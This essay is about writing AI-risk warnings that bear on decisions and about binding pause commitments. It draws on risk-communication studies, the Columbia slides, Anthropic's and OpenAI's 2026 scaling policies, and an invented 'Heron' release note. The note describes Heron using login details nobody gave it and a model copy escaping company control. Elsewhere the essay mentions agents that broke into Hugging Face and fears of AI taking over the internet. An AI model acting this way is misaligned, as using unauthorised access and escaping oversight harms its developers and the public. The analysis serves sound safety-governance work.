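| Sunk costs | The team that built a model, and an equally paid team new to it | The builders are readier to continue after the same test result |
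| Selection | Recruits who accept an offer, people who decline, and people who leave | Those who decline or leave have similar estimates but think they require more |
| Growing used to the risk | The same person's reaction to similar warnings over several years | Alarm falls without new evidence that the warnings are harmless |
| Weak feeling | Vivid incident logs and plain summaries | The logs produce more worry and more action |
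| Shared responsibility | A warning sent to one person and to five | The sole recipient is likelier to report it |

People who leave for ordinary reasons also wait for their shares to vest, so the test for pay should be whether departures jump more after vesting among those who cite safety. The summaries can also help identify numbing, because someone who feels too little has no reason to avoid them and would read them, understand them and carry on.

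A company's average level of alarm can fall because people grow used to the risk or because the most alarmed people leave, which is selection. Suppose ten people rate their alarm at a test result from 0 to 100, and eight say 50 and two say 100. The average is 60. If the two most alarmed people resign, it falls to 50 the next year, although nobody has become calmer. To tell the two explanations apart, the company has to keep surveying the same people, including those who leave.

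## Writing a risk message that bears on a choice

People may ignore even a good warning if they have grown used to the danger or would rather not know about it. A warning that doesn't make clear what is wrong or what to do about it would fail with almost any reader. NASA received such a warning in January 2003, 17 years after the Challenger accident.

### The Columbia slides

Shortly after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the crew were in orbit, Boeing engineers estimated the damage with a computer model based on earlier tests, and presented the results to NASA on slides. They titled the most important slide "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", meaning that the model usually overestimated damage. At the very bottom of the slide, they noted that the foam had a volume of about 1,920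 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. The foam was 640 times larger than the test pieces, so the tests could hardly show whether the wing would survive.

A manager who saw the slides summarised them for the people running the mission, who decided that the foam strike did not endanger the crew. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people aboard.

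Edward Tufte, a statistician who studies how people present data, found "significant" or "significantly" five times on that slide, with several meanings. The board that investigated the accident agreed that a senior manager could have read the slide without realising that lives were at stake.

The slides were only one cause. Foam had hit the shuttle on many earlier flights, managers had come to see it as a repair problem, and they did not pursue engineers' requests for photographs of the wing. The Boeing engineers had themselves reached a reassuring conclusion, so managers mainly missed how little the engineers knew. A better slide might have read: "We don't know whether the wing will survive re-entry. Our tests used foam 640 times smaller. Please get photographs by Monday."

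An employee who writes "I think there is a 10 percent chance this ends in catastrophe" gives a clear estimate of the danger, but a manager who reads it still doesn't know what might happen, when, or what she could do to prevent it.

### Name the event and the time span

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to reconstruct the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions that guests stated on the Lex Fridman podcast. The guests left about 40 percent of the definitions in that reasoning unstated, along with 32 percent of the claims about cause and effect. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

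The language models had to infer what guests left unstated, though two people checked the models' work for a sample of thirty speakers. If colleagues at an AI developer disagree about the same things as the guests, a writer gains little by explaining how terrible extinction would be. She should describe how the harm would happen and by when. It helps to choose an event that everyone could later agree had or had not happened, such as a copy of a model running outside the company's control for more than a week.

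### Give a number as well as words

The best-known evidence on probability words comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives certain phrases fixed meanings, such as "very likely" for a chance of more than 90 percent. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues) reports the probabilities that members of the public in 24 countries assigned to such phrases. According to Fordham University, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean about 70 percent. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) adds that readers in every sample placed the phrases closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended.

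Readers who interpret "very unlikely" this way will overestimate a small risk. Someone raising an alarm might welcome that, but words also hide differences between options. On NATO's scale for intelligence reports, chances of 1 percent and 9 percent are both "highly unlikely", so a manager who saw only the words could not tell that one option was nine times as dangerous.

Adding numbers to a risk message helps, although many readers still misunderstand it. Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, report that putting the intended numerical range in brackets after each IPCC probability phrase raised the share of interpretations that matched it from 28 to 54 percent. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested whether the words add anything by giving 1,202 participants a forecast about 1,000 displaced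 civilians. Numbers alone worked as well as words and numbers together, and both worked better than words alone. A writer therefore needs to give the number, but can keep the phrase if it makes the sentence read better.

Some phrases can also suggest there is nothing to worry about. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, compared "unlikely" with "there is a small possibility". Participants thought both meant about 20 percent, but 48 percent thought a scientist who called an outcome "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22 percent for "a small possibility". "Unlikely" also drew attention to reasons why the outcome would not happen. In another experiment, "10–33%" had much the same effect as "a small probability", though neither made people more concerned about the climate than "unlikely" did. Someone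 warning of a small chance of disaster should therefore write "a 3 percent chance that the model escapes" rather than "the model is unlikely to escape".

Even if a company gives everyone a list of what each phrase means, people may still respond differently to a phrase than to the matching number. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, gave 200 people in Britain lottery tickets that could win £2 and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell. People asked less for a ticket that was "likely" to win than for one with a 75 percent chance, even when they correctly understood "likely" to mean 75 percent. The experiment covered only gains, and the difference appeared only at medium and high probabilities, so it doesn't show how managers would respond to a small chance of a loss.

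Writers can make test results easier to understand with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases instead of percentages. Suppose 2 percent of models have a hidden flaw, and a test flags 80 percent of flawed models and 5 percent of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 20 have the flaw, and the test flags 16 of them along with 49 of the 980 sound models. So 16 of the 65 flagged models, or about 25 percent, are flawed. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that about 24 percent of people solved problems like this from natural frequencies, compared with 4 percent from probabilities. Since most people failed either way, the writer should do the calculation for them. The method adds little for a one-off catastrophe, because there are no past cases to count.

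### Give an estimate for each option

The note should give conditional estimates for the options the manager is choosing between. There is some evidence from medicine that people choose better when they see such figures side by side. In 2009 Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch tested a "drug facts box", a table showing how often good and bad outcomes occurred with and without a drug. Of the participants who saw the boxes for two heartburn drugs, 68 percent chose the more effective one, compared with 31 percent of those who saw the small print from real advertisements.

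The drug figures came from clinical trials, whereas estimates for a model launch rest largely on judgment. A table would make the launch estimates easier to compare but no more accurate.

### State the uncertainty and the evidence behind it

In five experiments with 5,780 people, published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces readers' trust. Readers who saw a numerical range around a figure, such as the number of unemployed people, recognised that it was uncertain but trusted it only slightly less. Trust fell more when the writer said only that the true figure could be higher or lower. Most of the figures described the present, so a range around a forecast of something unprecedented might affect trust differently.

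Readers also like a definite answer. Dhami and Mandel cite research in which people preferred single figures to ranges for food safety risks. A writer can give a definite answer and still show her uncertainty by stating her best estimate followed by a range.

Readers can't tell from a range whether it is based on 200 tests or a hunch, so the writer should describe the evidence and how closely it matches the situation being decided. The Boeing engineers left that comparison until the bottom of their slide. If colleagues disagree, the writer should also give their estimates and reasons.

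### Propose something the reader can do

A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into following its advice. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) combined results from 127 articles, covering 27,372 participants, and found that fear appeals had a fairly small average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour (*d* = 0.29).

Frightening messages had a larger effect on behaviour when they also assured readers that they could follow the advice and that it would work. In a 1966 study by Chu, the effect was 0.36 when the message gave little such assurance and 1.71 when it gave a lot. But in a smaller 1987 study by Wurtele and Maddux, the effect was largest when the message gave no assurance at all.

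Fear appeals also worked better when they recommended a single action, such as a vaccination, rather than a lasting habit, which is encouraging for someone writing about one launch.

The evidence on behaviour is weaker than the evidence on attitudes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study adding a fear appeal made no difference. Critics also argue that frightening messages make people defensive, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which such messages reliably backfired. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* traces this dispute back more than fifty years.

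Most of these studies concerned people's own health and safety, whereas a manager at an AI developer is deciding about a risk to everyone. Only 71 of the 248 samples in the meta-analysis measured fear, so the results don't show that fear itself persuaded people. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, advises against relying on fear alone, according to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015). The evidence supports adding a practical request more than it supports making a note more frightening. The request should also be within the reader's power. For example, a product manager may be able to limit who gets a model first, but she can't stop a global race.

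### Ask readers to discuss who bears the risk

In an experiment reported in *Risk-taking for others* (2022), students at the University of Pisa chose between two gambles that also affected a stranger. The fairer gamble gave the student €6 for certain and the stranger a five-in-six chance of €6. The selfish one gave the student €6 with a one-in-six chance of €16 instead, but cut the stranger's chance of getting anything to one in six.

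Half of the students who chose soon after reading the instructions took the selfish gamble. Among students who first spent four minutes discussing the consequences with one or two others facing the same choice, only 26 percent took it, even though they still chose in private. Text chat worked about as well as talking face to face.

Another group thought in silence for four minutes, and 36 percent of them took the selfish gamble, compared with 26 percent after discussion. That difference could easily have been due to chance, so the researchers ran more sessions. With these included, the figure was 49 percent after silent thought and still 26 percent after discussion. The difference grew because more of the silent thinkers took the gamble, so it is uncertain how much better discussion is than quiet thought.

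Students who had talked also expected fewer of their peers to choose selfishly, and the researchers estimated that this expectation explained much of the effect. Discussion at an AI developer might similarly help privately worried people discover that their colleagues are worried too. But it could have the opposite effect in a team where most people want to launch.

Someone sending a risk note could ask the recipients to spend ten minutes discussing who would be harmed before anyone says how they will vote. The students knew the exact odds and had only a few euros at stake, so managers with bonuses and deadlines may be harder to influence.

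### A rewritten note

None of the experiments described here tested staff at an AI developer. Technical staff might read probability words more consistently than the public does, but expertise doesn't guarantee this. Dhami and Mandel report that "possible" could span 63 percentage points for some physicians.

An employee could rewrite "I think there is a 10 percent chance this ends in catastrophe" for a particular release as follows. The model, people and numbers are invented.

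> On Thursday we need to decide whether to release Heron to all customers on 14 June or only to 50 vetted customers for the first eight weeks. I'm worried that a copy of Heron will run outside our control for more than a week within a year of release. I put the chance at 3 in 100 if we release it to everyone (plausible range 1 to 8) and 1 in 100 if we start with the 50 (0.5 to 3). In 11 of 200 test runs, Heron used login details that nobody had given it. We have tried a fix only on a smaller model, and eight weeks would let us test it on Heron. Our head of monitoring thinks we would catch an escaped copy within hours, and puts the chance below 1 in 100 for both options. If a copy did escape, I think there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would lead to human extinction or something comparably bad, but this is a guess and could be ten times too high or too low. Starting with 50 customers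 would delay about $40 million in sales, and a competitor might launch first. I'm asking you to approve the smaller release or, if you would rather release to everyone, to tell us which of these estimates you disagree with.

The decision comes first, so a manager who reads only one line knows what the note is about. A little evidence suggests that prominence helps. *When information security depends on font size* describes an experiment in which a prominent warning of a serious threat raised fear and intentions to take precautions more than a faint warning of a mild one. But the warnings differed in both prominence and severity, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

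The writer replaced "this ends in catastrophe" with an escape that lasts more than a week, because the company could check within a year whether it had happened. She also left out her overall estimate of catastrophe, 10 percent, because it covers every model that any company might build. By her figures, the smaller release lowers the chance of an escape by 2 in 100 and the chance of catastrophe by 2 in 100,000. Her overall estimate would fall only from 10 percent to 9.998 percent, but with 8.2 billion people alive, that small change would avert about 164,000 expected deaths.

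She keeps the chance of an escape separate from the chance that an escape would be catastrophic, because a manager who rejects the second estimate could still want to prevent escapes. She includes the test results and her colleague's objection so that readers can judge her numbers. Stating the cost shows that she has considered it and saves the manager from working it out.

She asks for one action that the manager can take on Thursday. The note doesn't cover what happens if the fix fails. That would require a threshold commitment, a promise made in advance to act on a particular result.

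### False precision and repeated alarms

Budescu writes that most people avoid exact probabilities because these can imply false precision. To avoid this, the writer left the figure of 164,000 expected deaths out of her note, since it depends on her guess of 1 in 1,000. If that guess is too high or too low by a factor of ten, the figure should be about 16,000 or 1.6 million.

Such totals can also make almost any delay look worthwhile. At $13 million per death averted, the figure the US Department of Transportation uses, a $40 million delay is worth its cost if it averts about three expected deaths. Someone could therefore justify nearly anything by inventing a tiny difference in extinction risk. Readers should look hardest at the claim that one option is safer than the other, and at whether the supposedly safer option could raise the risk in another way, such as by helping a careless competitor.

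Frequent warnings can also wear readers out. *Climate and nature emergency* (Cottey, 2022) recounts how scientists warned humanity about the environment in 1992 and again in 2017. Between the two warnings, nearly every measure kept worsening at about the same rate. One critic complained that the later warning contained so much convincing information that its message was lost. But people may have had other reasons for not acting, such as the cost.

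Tornado warnings provide better evidence. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths.

If a team's "3 in 100" estimates are right, about 97 of every 100 events it warns about at that level will not happen. A team that sends 30 such warnings should expect about one of the events to happen, and it can show that its estimates are reasonable only if it keeps a record of all 30. It can also send fewer warnings by writing only when the options differ in risk.

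Writers may be tempted to use vaguer language to protect their reputations. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, asked people to judge a financial adviser who had said either that a share was "unlikely" to rise substantially or that it had "about a 20% chance" of doing so. When the share fell, people found the adviser who had said "unlikely" more credible (*d* = 0.80). When it rose, they preferred the one who had given a number (*d* = 0.96). If the 20% estimate is accurate, the share will fail to rise substantially four times out of five, so the adviser will usually look better by avoiding numbers. Managers who want numbers should therefore judge writers on many forecasts rather than one.

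### Vivid stories and softened language

Adding detail to a story can make it seem more probable when it should seem less so. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. The typical answer was 0.14 percent. Other forecasters estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off, and they typically answered 0.47 percent. The second scenario can't be more likely than the first, because relations could also break off for other reasons.

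A writer could exploit this by describing an AI takeover in frightening detail. A story is fair if it helps readers understand how a failure could happen, but the writer should separately estimate how likely that failure is. If she quotes the most alarming of the 11 test runs in which Heron used the login details, she should also mention the 189 in which it didn't.

Companies also have reasons to soften internal warnings. Courts can order them to hand over documents, and an alarming sentence could help someone suing them or frighten investors. A 2008 training presentation at General Motors advised staff to avoid 69 words and phrases in their reports, including "catastrophic", "safety" and "Challenger". American regulators made the presentation public in 2014, after GM had taken years to recall cars with faulty ignition switches that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. Staff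 had long classed the fault as a matter of customer convenience.

Some editing of this kind does no harm. Calling a car a "death trap", another phrase on GM's list, would help few engineers make a better decision. A lawyer could take the word "worried" out of the Heron note without changing what the manager knows, but taking out the 3 in 100 or the 11 test runs would leave the manager knowing less. A company could let reviewers edit the wording of a risk note but require the author's agreement before anyone removes an estimate, a test result or a colleague's objection.

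## Tying an estimate to a decision, a person and a date

The manager who receives the Heron note may agree with every number in it, intend to approve the smaller release, and still do nothing on Thursday. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined the results of 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations (*d*), but behaviour changed by only 0.36. They later estimated that people carry out their intentions about half the time.

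### If-then plans

One remedy is an if-then plan, in which a person decides beforehand exactly when she will act, for example, "If it's 9 a.m. on Monday, I'll phone the clinic." Peter Gollwitzer, the psychologist who developed the idea, and Veronika Brandstätter asked students to write an account of their Christmas Eve within 48 hours. About three-quarters of those who had chosen a time and place beforehand wrote it on time, compared with a third of the rest.

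Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans in 2006 and found an average effect of 0.65 on whether people reached their goals. *The when and how of planning*, a follow-up by Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer, covers 642 tests. Average effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 depending on the outcome, and were larger when people were highly motivated and rehearsed their plans.

The benefit can be smaller in ordinary life. In a 2011 study by Katherine Milkman and colleagues, a company sent its employees letters inviting them to get flu shots at work. About 37 percent got one if their letter had a space for writing down a date and time, compared with 33 percent if it didn't. When Mariana Carrera and colleagues asked more than 800 gym members to plan their visits, attendance hardly changed.

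If-then plans mainly help people who forget or hesitate. A company rarely forgets a launch. Its managers are more likely to reconsider a promise once keeping it looks expensive, and an if-then plan doesn't prevent that. A precise plan is still useful to a company, because everyone can see when it is time to act.

Small groups can also benefit from such plans. In 2015 Frank Wieber, J. Lukas Thürmer and Gollwitzer asked groups of three to decide how much to invest in a project that was going badly. Groups cut back only if they had planned to look at the decision as a neutral observer would.

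Medical trials are a closer model for a company, because they give the decision to stop to people with no stake in continuing. In the late 1980s, American researchers tested whether drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would prevent deaths among people who had survived a heart attack. Many doctors already prescribed these drugs. An independent board watched the results, using limits it had agreed on beforehand, and stopped the trial of two drugs in April 1989. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on those two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

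### A commitment for Heron

The Heron note could propose that the company agree to a threshold commitment like this one before anyone knows whether the fix works.

> We will run 400 new tests of the fix before releasing Heron beyond the first 50 customers. If, in more than two of those tests, Heron uses login details that nobody gave it, it stays with those 50 customers until a new fix passes the same test. The head of security, whose bonus doesn't depend on sales, decides on the wider release by 7 August. If she hasn't decided by then, it doesn't go ahead. Anyone who disagrees with her can write to the board's safety committee, which must answer before the release. Only that committee can change these terms, and it must tell all staff why. Any change takes effect after 60 days.

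The condition should be something people can count, but a count can still mislead. Suppose the fix only partly works, and Heron still uses the login details in 2 percent of runs. If the test allows two failures, Heron would pass about 1 percent of the time with 400 runs, but 24 percent of the time with only 200. If the team could repeat the shorter test until Heron passed, it would have a better-than-even chance of passing within three attempts. The count therefore has to include every run from every attempt.

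The action has to change what happens next. If the company commits only to "review the release", it can hold a meeting and carry on, as NASA did when it declared the O-rings a launch constraint and then waived the constraint before each flight. A promise to do something drastic can be just as weak, because nobody expects the company to keep it. Holding Heron back from most customers would be costly, but people could believe the company would do it.

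The person who decides must have the power to stop the release and no financial reason to let it go ahead. A committee would bring back the problem of shared responsibility, and an executive could overrule a junior employee who had decided correctly. The company should also name a deputy for when the head of security is on holiday, or the decision may fall to whoever is available.

A deadline does little good without a rule for what happens if nobody meets it. In 2019 Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults, the options people get if they do nothing, and found that defaults strongly affected what people ended up with (*d* = 0.68). If Heron went to everyone unless a manager objected, a busy manager could approve the release by ignoring her email.

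The process for dissent fails if it sends the objection back to the manager who made the disputed decision, or if the answer comes after the release. Under a formal procedure at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with a safety decision can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel reviews it, and the employee can appeal the outcome.

Companies also need a rule for changing commitments that turn out to be mistaken, such as one based on a faulty test. Without such a rule, managers must either keep a bad promise or break it, and breaking one makes it easier to break the next. With the 60-day wait, the committee can still correct a mistake, but it can't change a commitment in time to allow a launch planned for next week.

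### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, had several of these parts. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the policy set capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, and to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. In the original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

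Anthropic removed that promise on 24 February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. Semafor reports that a board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens when he hears them, so he has his crew tie him up with ropes he can't untie.

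Anthropic may have been right about the effect of pausing alone, but it already had competitors in 2023, so it could have promised from the start to pause only if its main rivals did too. That promise would have been weaker, but Anthropic could have kept it. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Anthropic has also been revising the policy more often. It issued four versions in the policy's first 29 months and, according to its own list, five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Frequent changes can be improvements, and Anthropic publishes marked-up copies so readers can check them, but employees can't plan around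 a threshold that may be different next month.

### When an estimate sits just below the line

One of the policy's remaining thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, describes the threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects progress in its models at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's contribution is a plausible reason for the increase.

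Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the threshold.

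An estimate of 1.97 is a poor reason to act as though the threshold of 2 is far away. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4, there is about a 47 percent chance that the true figure is above 2. A company can build this uncertainty into the condition, for example by promising to act once it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that progress has doubled.

METR published a fuller study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on 5 November. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave speedups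 from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times.

Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion and have to rely on METR's judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said that the evidence could help other developers move faster, which may be true. But METR has shown that it will criticise the company. In May, it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey.

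In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's study came out, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Misleading investors is illegal, so this statement deserves more weight than a remark in an interview. METR's work may have prompted the change, though Anthropic had already come close to saying this.

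METR calls this an early warning threshold, and an early warning is useful only if someone then acts differently. Anthropic announced a training delay 20 days later, but attributed it to a higher standard for alignment and security rather than to the threshold.

### Amodei's essays and the delay

Amodei had argued for slowing down in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, agents as misaligned as those that broke into Hugging Face but more capable could take over the whole internet. He thought an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and that democratic countries coordinate on limits and then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed on its own only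 to giving evaluators this access.

By the end of November, Anthropic had brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). This fulfilled a promise within three months and makes Anthropic's other promises easier to check.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei described steps that required Anthropic to give up more. The company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, paused the general release of new frontier models, and limited its staff's use of one model while testing it further. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The table compares some of these statements with the promise that Anthropic withdrew.

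| Statement | Condition | Action | Date | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to pause, 2023 to February 2026 | Safeguards fall behind capabilities | Pause training | None | Anthropic could withdraw it, and did |
| Pretraining delay | Anthropic is satisfied with its safety and security progress | Start training | January at the earliest | "Satisfied" could mean almost anything |
| Release pause | Filters against misuse are good enough | Resume general release | None | Anthropic judges the filters |
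| Waiting period | A new model advances the frontier | Keep it out of capabilities research | First 14 days after training | It is an experiment that Anthropic can end |
| "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" | Anthropic decides that nobody can build AI safely | Stop | None | No particular evidence would trigger it |

The waiting period is the most precise. An evaluator with access to the company's computers could check whether anyone had used a new model too early. The promise to stop is the most important and the least precise, since it depends on people changing their minds when they have strong reasons not to. Amodei could make it more useful by describing two or three findings that would convince him.

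These steps may have little effect on the pace of AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled them in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). It estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so most of the six weeks isn't lost.

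The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same model. If Anthropic kept to it while AI increasingly took over the research, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Using the group's latest model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 60-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would gain only about four months, far less than the year or two he hoped for in September.

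The value of the pretraining delay also depends on what Anthropic does with the time. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a weakness that would have let someone steal the model, the delay could be very valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive on nearly the same day. To judge whether the delay helped in this way, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic planned to fix and whether it did.

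### OpenAI's framework and David Robinson

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, an internal advisory group recommends what to do about a dangerous capability, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. It is clear who decides, but those leaders are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

OpenAI's conditions differ from Anthropic's. Its highest threshold for self-improving AI, "Critical", includes producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping that up for several months. A developer whose progress had doubled in speed would meet Anthropic's threshold but remain well short of OpenAI's. OpenAI also stated in advance that it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks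 have really changed, and it must say publicly that it is making the adjustment. Stating an exception in advance is easier to defend than dropping a promise later, though each company could still use the other's conduct as a reason to relax.

OpenAI has also stopped work without a detailed rule. Sam Altman said the July break-in forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). As with Anthropic's delay, outsiders could see the pause but had no published condition for ending it.

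David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) also includes OpenAI's reply that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Robinson knew the company's safety process unusually well, so his criticism counts for more than an outsider's, but it is one person's account of a large organisation. The reply would be more convincing if OpenAI said who decides when to slow down, and on what evidence.

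### Protection for people who object

Someone who resigns can speak as an insider only once. Staff who want to object without leaving need protection. Anthropic's policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy also forbids retaliation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds legal duties for the largest developers.

The law protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing catastrophic risk if they report a specific and substantial danger to managers, the state's attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to whoever made the report. These developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law's protection for safety staff may not cover an engineer who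 works only on pretraining, although other California laws protect anyone who reports illegal conduct.

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A promise in a framework therefore has some legal force while it remains there. But a developer could still change its framework much as Anthropic did in February, provided it explained the change on time and met the law's other requirements.

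### Whether concern is changing conduct

Anthropic's actions since September are evidence that concern now affects what developers do. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In February the company had cited the same competition as a reason not to bind itself, but nine months later it accepted a delay that no rule or recent incident appears to have forced. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) also notes that Anthropic is moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

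Another commenter there asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who wants developers to stop unilaterally, is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of models remain before people lose control, so waiting 14 days for each would gain 84 days. He objects that Amodei recommends a longer wait but won't adopt it unless competitors do too. On this view, developers keep their commitments only until doing so becomes a burden.

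One earlier case supports both readings. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological weapons, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards that its existing policy required, despite the drawbacks for the company. But eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the policy's security standard so that it no longer covered theft of the model by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with special access.

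The evidence fits a company that will make moderate sacrifices when it chooses to, but does not want a rule to require them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. Amodei said the delay could continue "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". If a competitor releases a better model before then and Anthropic still waits for work it has described in advance, the more hopeful reading will look much stronger. If Anthropic starts on schedule without explaining what improved, outsiders will have learned little from the delay.

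### Measuring whether it worked

A company that tries to connect estimates to decisions could easily use the wrong measure of success. Higher estimates or more worried staff would show only that people's opinions had changed. The number of delayed launches is also misleading, since delaying a safe model achieves nothing.

A better measure is how many decisions the estimates changed. Managers would write down their plans before reading a risk note and record their decisions afterwards. Changes in either direction should count, because conditional estimates can show that a planned delay would hardly reduce the risk. To find out whether the notes caused the changes, the company could attach them to a random half of its decisions. If managers normally change 10 percent of their plans at this stage and the notes raise that to 30 percent, about 60 decisions in each half would usually be enough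 to detect the difference. A developer has too few major launches a year to reach that number, but it makes many smaller decisions about who may use a model and for what.

The company should also track how many warnings receive an answer before the decision they concern. An answer would have to accept the request, refuse it with a reason, or ask for particular evidence by a certain date, so a reply of "noted" wouldn't count. Staff who know their speed is being measured may close warnings without reading them, so a person outside the team should check a sample. It also matters which warnings went unanswered, because a team that answered 27 out of 30 on time has done badly if the other three concerned its most capable model.

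To compare conduct with promises, someone has to write the promises down before the results come in. Anthropic does this for some of its safety goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of finding ways around its own chemical and biological safeguards as effectively as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. It gave itself until 1 January 2027 and reports finishing on 6 October. Anthropic judged its own success, and reaching the goal didn't require it to give up a launch, so this is better evidence of competence than of restraint.

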